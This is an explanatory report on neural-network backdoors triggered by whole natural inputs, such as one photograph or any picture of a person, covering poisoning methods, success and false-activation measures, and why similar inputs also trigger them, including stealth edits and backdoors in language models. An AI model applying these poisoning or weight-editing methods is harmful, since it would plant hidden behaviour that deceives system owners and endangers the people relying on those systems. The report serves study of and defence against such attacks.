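# Neural network backdoors triggered by whole natural inputs, and their effect on similar inputs

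## What does it mean for a whole input to trigger a backdoor?

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present in the input. For example, a face recogniser with a backdoor might identify almost every visitor to an office correctly but identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the company's director. Since the first experiments in 2017, most research has studied pattern triggers, which are marks, objects (such as these glasses) or phrases that an attacker can add to many different inputs. A smaller literature studies whole-input triggers, where the attacker adds nothing and the trigger is either a complete natural input, such as one unretouched photograph, or a natural kind of input, such as any photograph of one person.

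The difference matters because natural inputs resemble one another. A photograph of a man resembles other photographs of him, photographs of his brother and, less closely, photographs of most men of his age and colouring. Some of these may also set off the backdoor. The backdoor's trigger family is the set of all inputs that set it off, whether or not the attacker intended them to. The size of this family affects how much harm the backdoor can do and how likely a tester is to find it by chance.

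### Classifiers, labels and feature space

A classifier assigns each input a label, the name of one category from a fixed list. A face recogniser, for example, has one label per person. Developers gather training data, a large collection of correctly labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match those in the data. The trained network is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

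A neural network converts an input into an intermediate description before assigning it a label. The network used in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) takes in 76,800 numbers, the colour values of a picture 160 pixels square, and reduces them to 512. Those 512 numbers serve as coordinates, so every photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space called the feature space. In a classifier, the last step from this space to the labels is a simple linear one, which works only if the points for each label lie together, apart from the rest. Training therefore pulls those points together. Two pictures of the same woman in different light can differ in nearly every pixel and still be close together in feature space.

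Some face recognisers compare two photographs instead of assigning each one a label from a list. They map both photographs to points in feature space, measure the distance or angle between the points, and report a match if it is below a threshold. This lets them compare people who were not in the training data, which is why passport checks and camera searches use this design.

### What counts as a backdoor, and how one gets in

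*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks through a single set of outputs. The model does its main task on ordinary inputs, about as well as a clean model would, and the attacker's task on inputs with the trigger. The attacker's task is usually to return one wrong answer that the attacker chose, called the target label.

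Behaviour alone does not settle whether a model fits this definition, because the word "backdoor" implies that somebody put the behaviour there. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a United States intelligence research programme that trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors (or "trojans", the older name), so that competing teams could try to tell which were which. A network that keeps misclassifying some category of input may have a backdoor or may have been trained badly, and the teams' detectors often confused the two. Clean models also learn exploitable shortcuts that nobody put there, such as associating cows with grass.

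An attacker can plant a backdoor in two main ways. The more studied one is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples to the training data or changes the labels of existing ones. Ordinary training on this data creates the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model. The other way is to change the weights directly, which requires access to the model but leaves no trace in the training data (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). Zehavi and colleagues planted their face-recognition backdoors this way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method falls between the two, because they tampered with the training code so that it generated poisoned examples during training and left the stored dataset clean.

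Fine-tuning means taking a model that somebody else has trained on a large dataset and training it a little further on examples of one's own task, often adjusting only the last layers. This common practice makes attacks easier, because an attacker can download a public model, tamper with it and offer the result as an innocent fine-tuned version.

In federated learning, many participants train one model together. Each trains a copy on private data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send changes that add a backdoor to the model, and the server never receives the data used to produce them.

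### A target, a key and the inputs it opens

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) offers one of the oldest and most useful vocabularies for comparing triggers. It describes an attacker by a target label $y^t$, a key $k$, and a function $\Sigma$ that maps the key to $\Sigma(k)$, the set of inputs the attacker wants classified as $y^t$. The key is like the secret password in a conventional software backdoor. Kinds of trigger differ in how $\Sigma(k)$ relates to $k$. In the examples below, a face recogniser controls an office door, and the target label is the director, who may enter every room.

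Suppose first that the key is a picture of a pair of glasses. The system normally handles face photographs, so the key is not one of its usual inputs. A second function, which Chen and colleagues write $\Pi(k, x)$, combines the key with any ordinary photograph $x$. $\Sigma(k)$ is the set of everything this function can produce, which here is every photograph of a human face wearing these glasses. This is a pattern trigger, in which all members of an enormous set share one visible element.

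Now let the key be one photograph of the attacker. It is itself a possible input, and nothing needs adding to it. Chen and colleagues call this an input-instance key. They did not let $\Sigma(k)$ contain the photograph alone, however, because cameras introduce small variations. Their concrete choice was

$$\Sigma_{\text{rand}}(k) = \{\text{clip}(k + \delta) \mid \delta \in [-5, 5]^{H \times W \times 3}\},$$

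where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the picture and the 3 stands for its colour channels. In words, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 5, and "clip" keeps the result on the scale. To a human eye every member of this set is the same photograph.

The formula does not cover the scenario that motivates it, in which an attacker walks up to a camera and the system identifies him as someone else. A new picture of his face, with the head turned or the light changed, lies far outside $\Sigma_{\text{rand}}(k)$. Chen and colleagues reported success with single-photograph keys on inputs from $\Sigma_{\text{rand}}(k)$, but this does not establish whether new pictures of the attacker would also trigger the backdoor.

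For the backdoor to cover the man himself, the key must be his identity, and $\Sigma(k)$ must contain every photograph of him, past or future. Chen and colleagues have no category for this, though their notation can express it. Zehavi and colleagues built backdoors of this type for systems that compare pairs of photographs. One kind makes the system classify two pictures of a chosen person as different people. Another makes it match pictures of two different people, so the attacker's face would pass for the director's at the office door.

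When the key is a natural kind, $\Sigma$ is no longer a procedure for generating inputs. A program can generate millions of members of $\Sigma_{\text{rand}}(k)$ or paste glasses on any face, but no formula produces all photographs of a person. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner et al., 2026) therefore replaces the function with a probability distribution. The attacker picks a source of natural inputs, draws samples from it, gives them all the target label and adds them to the training data. The samples need not share a patch of pixels or any other part that could be cut out.

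In both whole-input cases, the planted answer can conflict with the correct one, because a natural trigger may already occur among the inputs that the model has to get right. Pattern triggers largely avoid this conflict. Glasses of one particular design, for example, hardly ever appear in ordinary data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that the triggering inputs must be a small subset of the ordinary ones, since the backdoor task and the original task contradict each other on those inputs. Berta and colleagues go further and expect an attacker to choose inputs with little or no overlap with the original task. In both accounts, the attacker wants a trigger that is natural but rare, such as green cars rather than cars in general.

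### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. A pattern trigger requires the attacker to modify both the model beforehand and the input later. A whole-input trigger requires modifying only the model. No attacker need be involved when the model is used, since a member of the public may submit a photograph that happens to belong to $\Sigma(k)$.

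In practice, a planted trigger can be hard to tell from an adversarial pattern that would work on a clean model. Reese and colleagues note that a patch that reliably causes misclassification could be either one, and that the two behave very similarly. They tried to distinguish them by training their test models to resist adversarial changes.

Standard definitions of a backdoor do not yet cover triggers that are whole inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a backdoor by a pattern inserted into the input, and say that such attacks require control of both training data and test data. A single photograph presented unchanged is closer to what they call targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few chosen samples. A backdoor triggered by every picture of a person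 resembles their "subpopulation" poisoning, which targets a group of inputs that share features or lie close together in the model's internal space. Evidence about whole-input triggers therefore appears under several names.

### Three measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of trigger inputs that receive the target label. It estimates the probability that $f_\theta(x) = y^t$ when $x$ comes from $\Sigma(k)$, and Chen and colleagues give 90% as an example of a high value. The rate means little on its own, because a broken model that identified everyone as the director would score 100%. It also needs to be compared with the clean model's rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor that made a model classify film reviews as positive if they mentioned the filmmaker Ed Wood. The backdoor succeeded 98% of the time, but the clean model, which had only two labels to choose from,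 already gave the target label in 53% of cases.

Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, can show that a backdoored model still works in general, but it can miss subtler effects. In the film-review experiment, it was about 91% with and without the backdoor, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain by noting that only a few of the test reviews mentioned Ed Wood. A test set drawn from everyday inputs contains few that resemble a rare trigger, so a backdoor could affect many similar inputs and barely change the average.

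This is why a third measure, false activation, tracks how often the model wrongly gives the target label to inputs outside $\Sigma(k)$. Chen and colleagues measured it by presenting a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses or a different photograph, and held that the rate should be zero. They counted every wrong key that received the target label, regardless of the model's confidence, but counted an attack as successful only if confidence exceeded 0.85.

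Many later experiments left this measure out. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), a study of face recognition with real objects as triggers, evaluates its attacks only by model accuracy and attack success rate. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) shows that both numbers can be high even when a backdoor also responds to unintended inputs. Its backdoor was supposed to respond to one group of people wearing one object. With a fake beard as the trigger, attack success was 98.7% and accuracy was 99.9%, but similar-looking objects on people in that group set off the backdoor 50.8% of the time, and the trigger on people outside it did so 12.5% of the time.

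A false-activation rate also depends heavily on which inputs the experimenters try. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored language models on 5,000 general-purpose queries and found false activation in 0.3% or fewer of them when the trigger combined two or more words. This shows that everyday use will rarely expose the backdoor, but random queries seldom resemble the trigger, so the test doesn't show how close an input must be to activate the backdoor. Measuring that requires inputs that nearly match the trigger. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested image generators on nine sets of 100 prompts, each containing an incomplete version of the trigger, and found that false activation generally fell as the prompts grew less similar to the trigger.

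For whole-input triggers, whether an activation counts as a success or a false activation depends on the choice of $\Sigma$, the set of inputs intended to trigger the backdoor. Suppose the poisoned examples showed one photograph of the attacker, and a second photograph of him also activates the backdoor. This is a success if the key is the person but a false activation if the key is the picture, even though the network is the same. An experiment therefore has to state its intended set for readers to interpret its success and false activation rates.

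### "Semantic", "natural" and "physical"

The names for these backdoors vary from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues call a pair of glasses a pattern key, Vassilev and colleagues list sunglasses among physical triggers, and Abbasi and colleagues put glasses under "semantic" triggers, meaning natural attributes and accessories. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use "semantic" for a feature that can already be present in an unmodified input. Berta and colleagues use the word for natural inputs from outside the model's normal range, and add that one could count physical backdoors as a special case. In work on language, "semantic" may refer to the meaning of a whole prompt or only to a combination of words. The meaning of "natural" also varies. Abbasi and colleagues apply it to reflections that an attacker adds to a picture, while Reese and colleagues apply it to flaws that nobody planted.

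This report calls a backdoor semantic if it responds to the natural content or meaning of an input. Glasses count as a pattern trigger, even when someone physically wears them, because they can go on any face. "Physical" means only that the trigger reaches the model through a camera or another sensor. "Natural" means unaltered, and a flaw that nobody planted does not count as a backdoor. The name Ed Wood is a pattern that can also occur naturally, since an attacker could insert it into any review and reviewers also write it unprompted. It triggers the backdoor either way.

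## What happens when one photograph is the trigger?

The smallest whole-input trigger is a single picture. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of trigger in 2017 on two face recognisers that are now long out of date. Their experiment is still a good place to start because it is simple. They put the wrong name on a few copies of one photograph and trained the network as usual.

### Five copies of one photograph

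The data consisted of about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos, showing 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues kept ten images of each person for testing. They took the attacker's photographs from a separate portion of the data, so the attacker used none of the genuine training images. Their first network, DeepID, had nine layers and took images of 47 by 55 pixels. After training on clean data, it correctly identified the person in 97.83% of the test images.

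In each run, the researchers randomly picked one face photograph as the key and another person's name as the target label. They made five copies of the photograph, each with slightly different random noise, gave all five the target label and added them to the training data. Then they trained DeepID from scratch and tested it on the original photograph, which was not among the five, and on 20 new noisy copies.

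All 21 test images received the target label in all ten runs, with a confidence close to 1. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, so at least one backdoored model scored slightly higher than the clean one. When another image replaced the key, the attack success rate was 0%, even counting low-confidence answers. Ten successes in ten runs do not prove that the attack always works, because an attack that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed every time in about one in 18 sets of ten runs.

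Two repetitions make a failure rate that high hard to believe. The first used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million images of celebrities. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer, partly to see whether clean pretraining would protect the model. It did not, and five poisoned copies again gave the attack 100% success. For the second, they took 50 new photographs of five friends with an ordinary camera. They used each photograph as a separate key with a random target label, and five poisoned copies were enough every time.

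### Why five examples can be enough

Five images among 600,000 is one in 120,000, which sounds far too few to matter. But a network goes through its training data many times, in rounds called epochs. Some people in the YouTube data had far more images than others, so in each epoch Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person to even this out. Suppose the person whose name is the target label had 400 genuine images (an assumed figure, a little below the average for the dataset). Adding the five poisoned copies makes 405, and the expected number of poisoned copies in one epoch's draw is

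$$90 \times \frac{5}{400 + 5} \approx 1.1.$$

DeepID trained for 450 epochs, so it would have trained on copies of the mislabelled photograph about 500 times. For VGG-Face, which trained for only 50 epochs, the figure is about 56. Because the copies are almost identical, each one reinforces the same association between the photograph and the wrong label.

The network also has enough capacity to memorize the exception. DeepID ended up labelling 99.94% of its training images correctly, so it had fitted nearly every example, including odd ones. Chen and colleagues explain that a large network can fit whatever is in its training data. They add that the test copies came from the same random process as the poisoned copies, so a network that fits the poisoned copies will also give the test copies the attacker's label. On VGG-Face, the first 37 layers were fixed, so the network could not develop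 new features for the photograph. Adjusting the last layer was enough to change the label of one small region of feature space.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues remark that an attacker who controls the labels can simply add the chosen image to the training data with a false label and rely on overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorize individual training examples. They treated this as too easy and studied the harder case in which the attacker does not control the labels.

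### Comparison with glasses and blended patterns

Pattern triggers usually needed more poisoned examples. With DeepID, a medium-sized pair of purple sunglasses pasted onto faces needed 57 to reach about 90% success. Chen and colleagues also blended a pattern faintly over the whole photograph. With 115 poisoned examples, a pattern of random noise reached 97% success and a Hello Kitty cartoon reached 83%.

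This is probably because the network has to learn that the sunglasses outweigh everything else it has learned about more than a thousand faces, in any pose, whereas it only has to memorize a single photograph. Working on any face also makes the pattern more useful to an attacker, since anyone can put on the glasses.

The size of the gap is only a rough estimate. The numbers 57 and 115 are close to 0.05% and 0.1% of the 115,470 images in an epoch, so they were probably steps on a preset scale and not the smallest numbers that would work. The gap also depends heavily on the pattern. On VGG-Face, 11 examples of the random-noise pattern gave 99.86% success, while the cartoon needed 1,154 examples to reach 92.70%. A single photograph needed fewer examples than any pattern in these experiments, but the noise pattern needed only about twice as many.

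The gap was much larger in a different kind of model. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied systems like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures on the web. Such a model learns to place each picture close to its caption in a shared feature space, and it classifies a new picture by finding the nearest of several written descriptions. They paired one picture with false captions. When 3 of 3 million training examples were false, the model gave that picture the intended label, out of 1,000 possible ones, in 40% of trials. With a small patch as the trigger, it took about 300 false examples to reach 50%. The single picture therefore needed about a hundredth as many false examples, though it failed in most trials. In a dataset five times as large, 15 false examples worked in 20% of trials.

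### Noisy copies are not new photographs

The 100% success rate in the face experiments applies only to the key photograph and noisy copies of it, in which each colour value changes by at most 2% of its range. This shows that the backdoor tolerates the kind of noise a camera sensor might add, but it doesn't show that other photographs of the same person trigger the backdoor.

The camera photographs also don't show whether a backdoor triggered by one photograph responds to similar ones. Chen and colleagues photographed each friend from five angles, but used each picture as the key for its own test. They report no test that trained on one angle and tested on another. They did test glasses on photographs outside the training data, training on four friends' photographs and testing on the fifth friend's. Results varied widely between people. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples gave 100% success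 for two of the five friends, while for the others even 200 examples left some photographs unaffected.

The other two measures also can't show whether the backdoor covered only the key photograph or other pictures of the same man too. The wrong key was just "another image", so it may never have been another picture of him. Clean accuracy is too coarse to reveal the difference. The test set had 12,830 images, ten for each of 1,283 people. If the man was one of them and the backdoor had spread to all ten of his test images, accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.08 percentage points, well within the 0.35-point variation between runs.

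### Changing the answer for one image without false labels

Shafahi and colleagues took on the harder problem of making a network misclassify one particular, unaltered test image when every training example has a label that a human checker would accept. This is targeted poisoning, which some authors call "triggerless" because nobody adds anything to the test image. Here the image itself is the trigger, and $\Sigma(k)$ contains only that image.

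In this method, the attacker subtly alters an ordinary picture from the category that the network should wrongly choose, say a dog. The picture still looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but in feature space, the network's internal description of images, it now nearly matches the chosen image, say a particular fish. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. During training, the network has to put the altered dog on the dog side of the boundary between the two categories, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

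The first test used a large pretrained network in which only the last layer was trained, to tell dogs from fish. In 1,099 runs, each with a different chosen image, a single altered training example made the network misclassify that image every time. The network's median confidence in these wrong answers was 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. Adding the altered example rotated the last layer's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, a large change for one example among 1,801.

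Shafahi and colleagues note that this perfect score depended on the setting. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any set of labels exactly. When they trained all the layers of a smaller network, one altered picture no longer worked. The early layers changed until the network represented that picture like the ordinary members of its own category rather than like the chosen image. Using about 50 varied pictures, each containing a faint trace of the chosen image, succeeded in up to 60% of trials. Unlike in the first setting, the decision boundary hardly moved, and the chosen image shifted across it in feature space.

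Two later methods dealt with more demanding conditions. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to work on networks that the attacker has never seen, whose feature spaces differ somewhat from the attacker's own. It uses several altered examples whose average position in feature space coincides with the chosen image. If the last layer is linear and gives all of these examples one label, it must give the same label to every point between them, so an image in the middle can still get that label if the positions shift a little. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reports the first method to cause a targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from random weights on the full ImageNet dataset, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The method, called gradient matching, alters examples so that they push the network's weights in the same direction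 as a falsely labelled copy of the chosen image would.

### How reliable targeted poisoning is

The success rates in these papers came from very different set-ups. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced feature collision under conditions close to the original ones, with 92% success, and then changed one condition at a time. The success rate fell to 4% with a more modern network, and to 51% when they trained the original network with a common procedure that included randomly flipped and cropped pictures.

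They also compared the methods on equal terms, using two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and TinyImageNet (200 categories). The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen image received the intended wrong label. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Training conditions | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer only, attacker has the same network | 22 | 85 | – |
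| CIFAR-10, last layer only, attacker has a different network | 7 | 8.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, all layers from scratch | 1.3 | 2.3 | 26 |
| TinyImageNet, last layer only, attacker has the same network | 49 | 100 | – |
| TinyImageNet, last layer only, attacker has a different network | 2 | 10.5 | – |
| TinyImageNet, all layers from scratch | 4 | 44 | 32 |

No method worked well in every setting. The attacker's knowledge of the victim's network made the largest difference, and without it even the best method worked about one time in ten. Falsely labelled copies of the picture do not require this knowledge, because the network trains on the picture itself and not on a stand-in that resembles it only in certain feature spaces. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the network, and their five copies worked on both networks they tried.

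Average rates also hide large differences between individual images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10. They tried each of the nine wrong labels for every picture, with eight training runs for each combination. The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the combinations succeeded in all eight runs, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. (The average itself is well above the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the same method, the same type of network and the same share of altered training images, which is another sign of how much the details matter.)

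Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which images are vulnerable without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is how consistently clean networks classify an image correctly during training. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks, each from a different random start, and recorded each network's label for the image after each of 40 epochs. The image's score is the share of those 4,000 labels that were correct.

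Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Part of the gap may be trivial, because no poisoning is needed when the clean model already gives the intended wrong label, as it did in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label across all ten categories. The measure also failed to predict vulnerability on TinyImageNet, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per category. The CIFAR-10 result still makes sense, because an image that networks classify easily lies deep inside its own category, where many correctly labelled neighbours make its predicted label harder to change.

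Aghakhani and colleagues also found that when their attack failed, the main reason was that the training data contained genuine pictures from the chosen image's own category that were very close to it in feature space. Altering the poisoned pictures more strongly hardly helped, but increasing their number from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 57.75%. An unusual picture, with few genuine neighbours, is therefore a better trigger than a typical one. Shafahi and colleagues found this too, with a success rate of 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% on randomly chosen ones.

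### Other views of the same object

All of these tests used exactly the image that the attacker had prepared for. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested slightly different images, as an attacker would face when trying to make a real car go unrecognised on the road. They had no second photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they flipped the chosen images left to right, a change that a person would hardly notice. The success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision, and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope, a forerunner of the bullseye method. They concluded that such attacks threaten physical objects less than earlier papers had suggested.

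The flip may be a harsher test than it looks, though, because the networks in this comparison were trained without flipped pictures and so weren't taught to treat a picture and its mirror image alike. Most image classifiers are trained on flipped pictures, which should bring a picture and its mirror image closer together in feature space. The backdoor might then carry over to the mirror image more often, although the attack works less well on such networks to begin with.

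Aghakhani and colleagues used a collection of real photographs that shows 20 cars from all sides, with a picture every 3 or 4 degrees of rotation. They kept the 14 cars that their networks recognised most reliably and tried to get each one classified as a frog. In one version, the attacker prepared the poisoned examples from a single view of the car. In another, the attacker used five views spaced evenly around the car and matched the average of their positions in feature space. Both versions used five poisoned examples, and the test used only views that the attacker had not used.

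When only the last layer was trained, the network classified 49.56% of the unseen views as frogs with five views. This was over 16 percentage points more than with one view, so the rate with one view must have been roughly a third. When all layers were trained, using several views raised the rate by 12 points.

Aghakhani and colleagues present the single-view result as a weakness, which it is for an attacker who wants a car to pass every camera. But for an attacker who meant to target only one picture, affecting a third of the other views is a lot of unintended spread. That third is an average over views from all around the car. Some unseen views were only a few degrees from the attacker's and others showed the opposite side, so the rate may be much higher than a third for near neighbours and much lower for distant views.

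## Why do similar inputs set off the backdoor too, and how far does this reach?

Other views of a car can trigger a backdoor trained on one view because a network's label depends only on the features it computes from a picture. If two pictures have nearly the same features, the last layer will usually give them the same label. Training on a falsely labelled photograph therefore changes the label of a small region of feature space, and every other input in that region gets the target label too.

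### Similarity scores and thresholds

A common measure of closeness in feature space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the trigger is one photograph of a man. To use invented numbers, a noisy copy might score 0.98 against the original, another photograph of him 0.75, and a photograph of a stranger 0.15. If the backdoor responds to anything above 0.9, its trigger family contains the noisy copies and little else. If it responds to anything above 0.6, the family also includes other photographs of the man and perhaps some of his brother, but not the photograph of the stranger.

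Nobody sets such a threshold when a backdoor comes from poisoned data, but a simplified model shows where one could come from. Let $z$ be the feature vector of an input and $\tau$ that of the trigger, both scaled to length 1, so that their product $\langle z, \tau\rangle$ is their cosine similarity. Suppose training on the poisoned copies adds $a\langle z, \tau\rangle$ to the target label's score, where $a$ is the strength of the planted association. Let $m(z)$ be the correct label's lead over the target label in a clean network. The target label then wins when

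$$\langle z, \tau\rangle > \frac{m(z)}{a}.$$

With $a = 10$, an input whose correct label leads by 9 needs a similarity above 0.9 to set off the backdoor, while one with a lead of 6 needs only 0.6. The threshold is therefore lower for inputs the clean network was unsure about. Strengthening the association lowers every threshold, so more inputs set off the backdoor. Correctly labelled pictures close to the trigger counteract this, because training also has to keep their labels right. This fits Aghakhani and colleagues' finding that genuine neighbours were the main reason their attack failed. The model is simplified, since training a real network can change the features as well as the scores.

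Distance in feature space can differ greatly from distance in pixels, as feature collisions show, and people can't reliably judge it either. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass may represent an image of a cow on a beach as far from other cow images, and an image of an empty meadow as closer to them than any person would judge it to be. A trigger family can therefore exclude inputs that seem obviously similar to the trigger and include inputs that nobody would think to test.

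### Memorising an example or learning a rule

A network that labels a poisoned photograph as the director may have memorised that one picture, or it may have learned a rule, such as "this man is the director" or "a red scarf means the director". Either would give perfect results on noisy copies of the photograph.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, give memorisation an exact meaning. For a training example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

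$$\text{mem}(i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in the training data}] - P[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probability is over the randomness of training. A photograph of the attacker under the director's name should score close to 1, because a network that never saw it would hardly ever give that answer.

Memorised examples can still affect other inputs. To measure how much one training example changes the answer on a test image, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared those that had seen the example with those that had not. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. In most of these pairs, the two images were visibly alike.

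These results come from ordinary data, and the images in each pair belong to the same category, so they do not measure backdoors. But the training algorithm processes false labels the same way as true ones, so a mislabelled photograph should shift predictions for similar images towards its label in the same way. The effect was also rare. About 32% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, or over 400,000, had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, and at most about one in 250 of those strongly affected any test image. However, the test set has only 50,000 images, and few of them closely resemble any particular training image.

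An experimenter can test whether a model has memorised an input or learned a rule by keeping the suspected element and changing everything else, then doing the opposite. If the model has learned a rule about a red scarf, the backdoor should still work when someone else wears the scarf and fail when the scarf is removed. A memorised picture should instead lose its effect gradually as any part of it changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a language model, using 42 variants of a trigger phrase. The results ruled out the general rule that the researchers had expected and supported a narrower explanation.

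Two measurements also provide indirect evidence, though neither shows which other inputs the backdoor covers. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that networks learn examples with a pattern trigger faster than clean ones, which suggests a simple rule linking the pattern to the target label. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that changing a network's answer on a memorised, mislabelled example requires altering far fewer neurons than changing it on a clean one.

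The rest of the training data also affects which rule the network learns. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training data contained 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network called only 9.8% of new pictures of those last four digits a 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never called the four digits a 7 without the patch.

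In the first training set, every 0 to 4 was labelled 7, so the network could learn the false labels from the shape of the digits. The added pictures ruled that out and left the patch as the best explanation. The same ambiguity should arise with photographs. If every picture of a certain man shows him in his kitchen and has the wrong name, the network could link that name to either the man or the kitchen. Correctly labelled pictures of other people in that kitchen would favour the link to the man. The digit experiment did not test whole-input triggers, so the photograph example is only a prediction from this explanation.

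In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when a model can fit such exceptions. Their "memorization capacity" is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary data correctly with probability 1. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose inputs have more dimensions than the ordinary data uses. A trigger that shifts inputs along an unused dimension can change their labels without affecting any ordinary input. The backdoored classifier would also change the label of any other input far enough along that dimension.

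The theorems cover two-label problems and triggers added to an input, but the definition also fits triggers that are whole inputs. One particular photograph has practically no chance of appearing in ordinary data, so the model can learn an exception for it without losing accuracy on that data. The model would lose accuracy if the exception covered all photographs of someone it must recognise, because ordinary data includes such photographs.

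### Why unrelated inputs rarely activate an edit

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how often unrelated inputs can set off one kind of backdoor, which is made by directly changing a language model's weights to alter its response to one chosen prompt. The same technique can correct a known mistake or plant an attack. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, 2020) introduced the idea for classifiers in general, with changes that affect a small set of inputs, perhaps only one, but not the results on a validation set.

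The theorem treats each prompt as a feature vector of length 1. The edit activates when the cosine similarity between a prompt and the trigger is at least $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is a small number fixed in advance. The main experiments use $\theta = 0.005$, so the similarity must be at least 0.995.

How often this happens by chance depends on how spread out the features of ordinary prompts are. Sutton and colleagues measure the spread by intrinsic dimension. For a source of prompts $D$ and a cut-off $\delta$, it is

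$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P(\langle x - y, y\rangle \ge \delta),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the feature vectors of two prompts drawn independently from $D$. For vectors of length 1, $\langle x - y, y\rangle$ is simply their cosine similarity minus 1. The dimension is therefore high when two random prompts rarely have similar features, and it rises by one each time the chance of a close match halves. The name comes from a calibration: for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the formula gives exactly $d$ when $\delta = 0$.

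The selectivity theorem then states that, for any fixed trigger,

$$P(\text{a random prompt activates the edit}) \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1 + n(D, \delta))}, \qquad \delta = 2\theta(\theta - 2).$$

The proof uses two prompts drawn independently. The chance that both activate the edit is the square of the chance that one does. If both do, they are close to the trigger, so they are also fairly close to each other. With $\theta = 0.005$, their similarity must be at least 0.98. The chance that both activate the edit is therefore at most the chance that two random prompts are this similar, which is $2^{-(1+n)}$ by definition. Taking the square root gives the theorem.

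The exponential fall comes partly from how the dimension is defined, as the logarithm of a probability. The result is useful because one measurement on ordinary prompts gives a limit for every possible trigger.

In one layer of GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, Sutton and colleagues measured a dimension of 16.7, which limits the false-activation rate to $2^{-8.85}$, or about 0.2%. In the feature space of an older editing method, the dimension at the same layer was 13.9, which would give a limit of about 0.6%. When they tested 1,000 edits to this layer on 8,640 passages of general text, the false-activation rate was zero.

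With a threshold of $\theta = 0.05$, which accepts similarities down to 0.95, the guaranteed limit was about 10% or higher in most layers of most models. With $\theta = 0.005$, it was close to zero in the middle and later layers. These are worst-case limits, not observed rates, but they show how much a small change in the threshold can matter.

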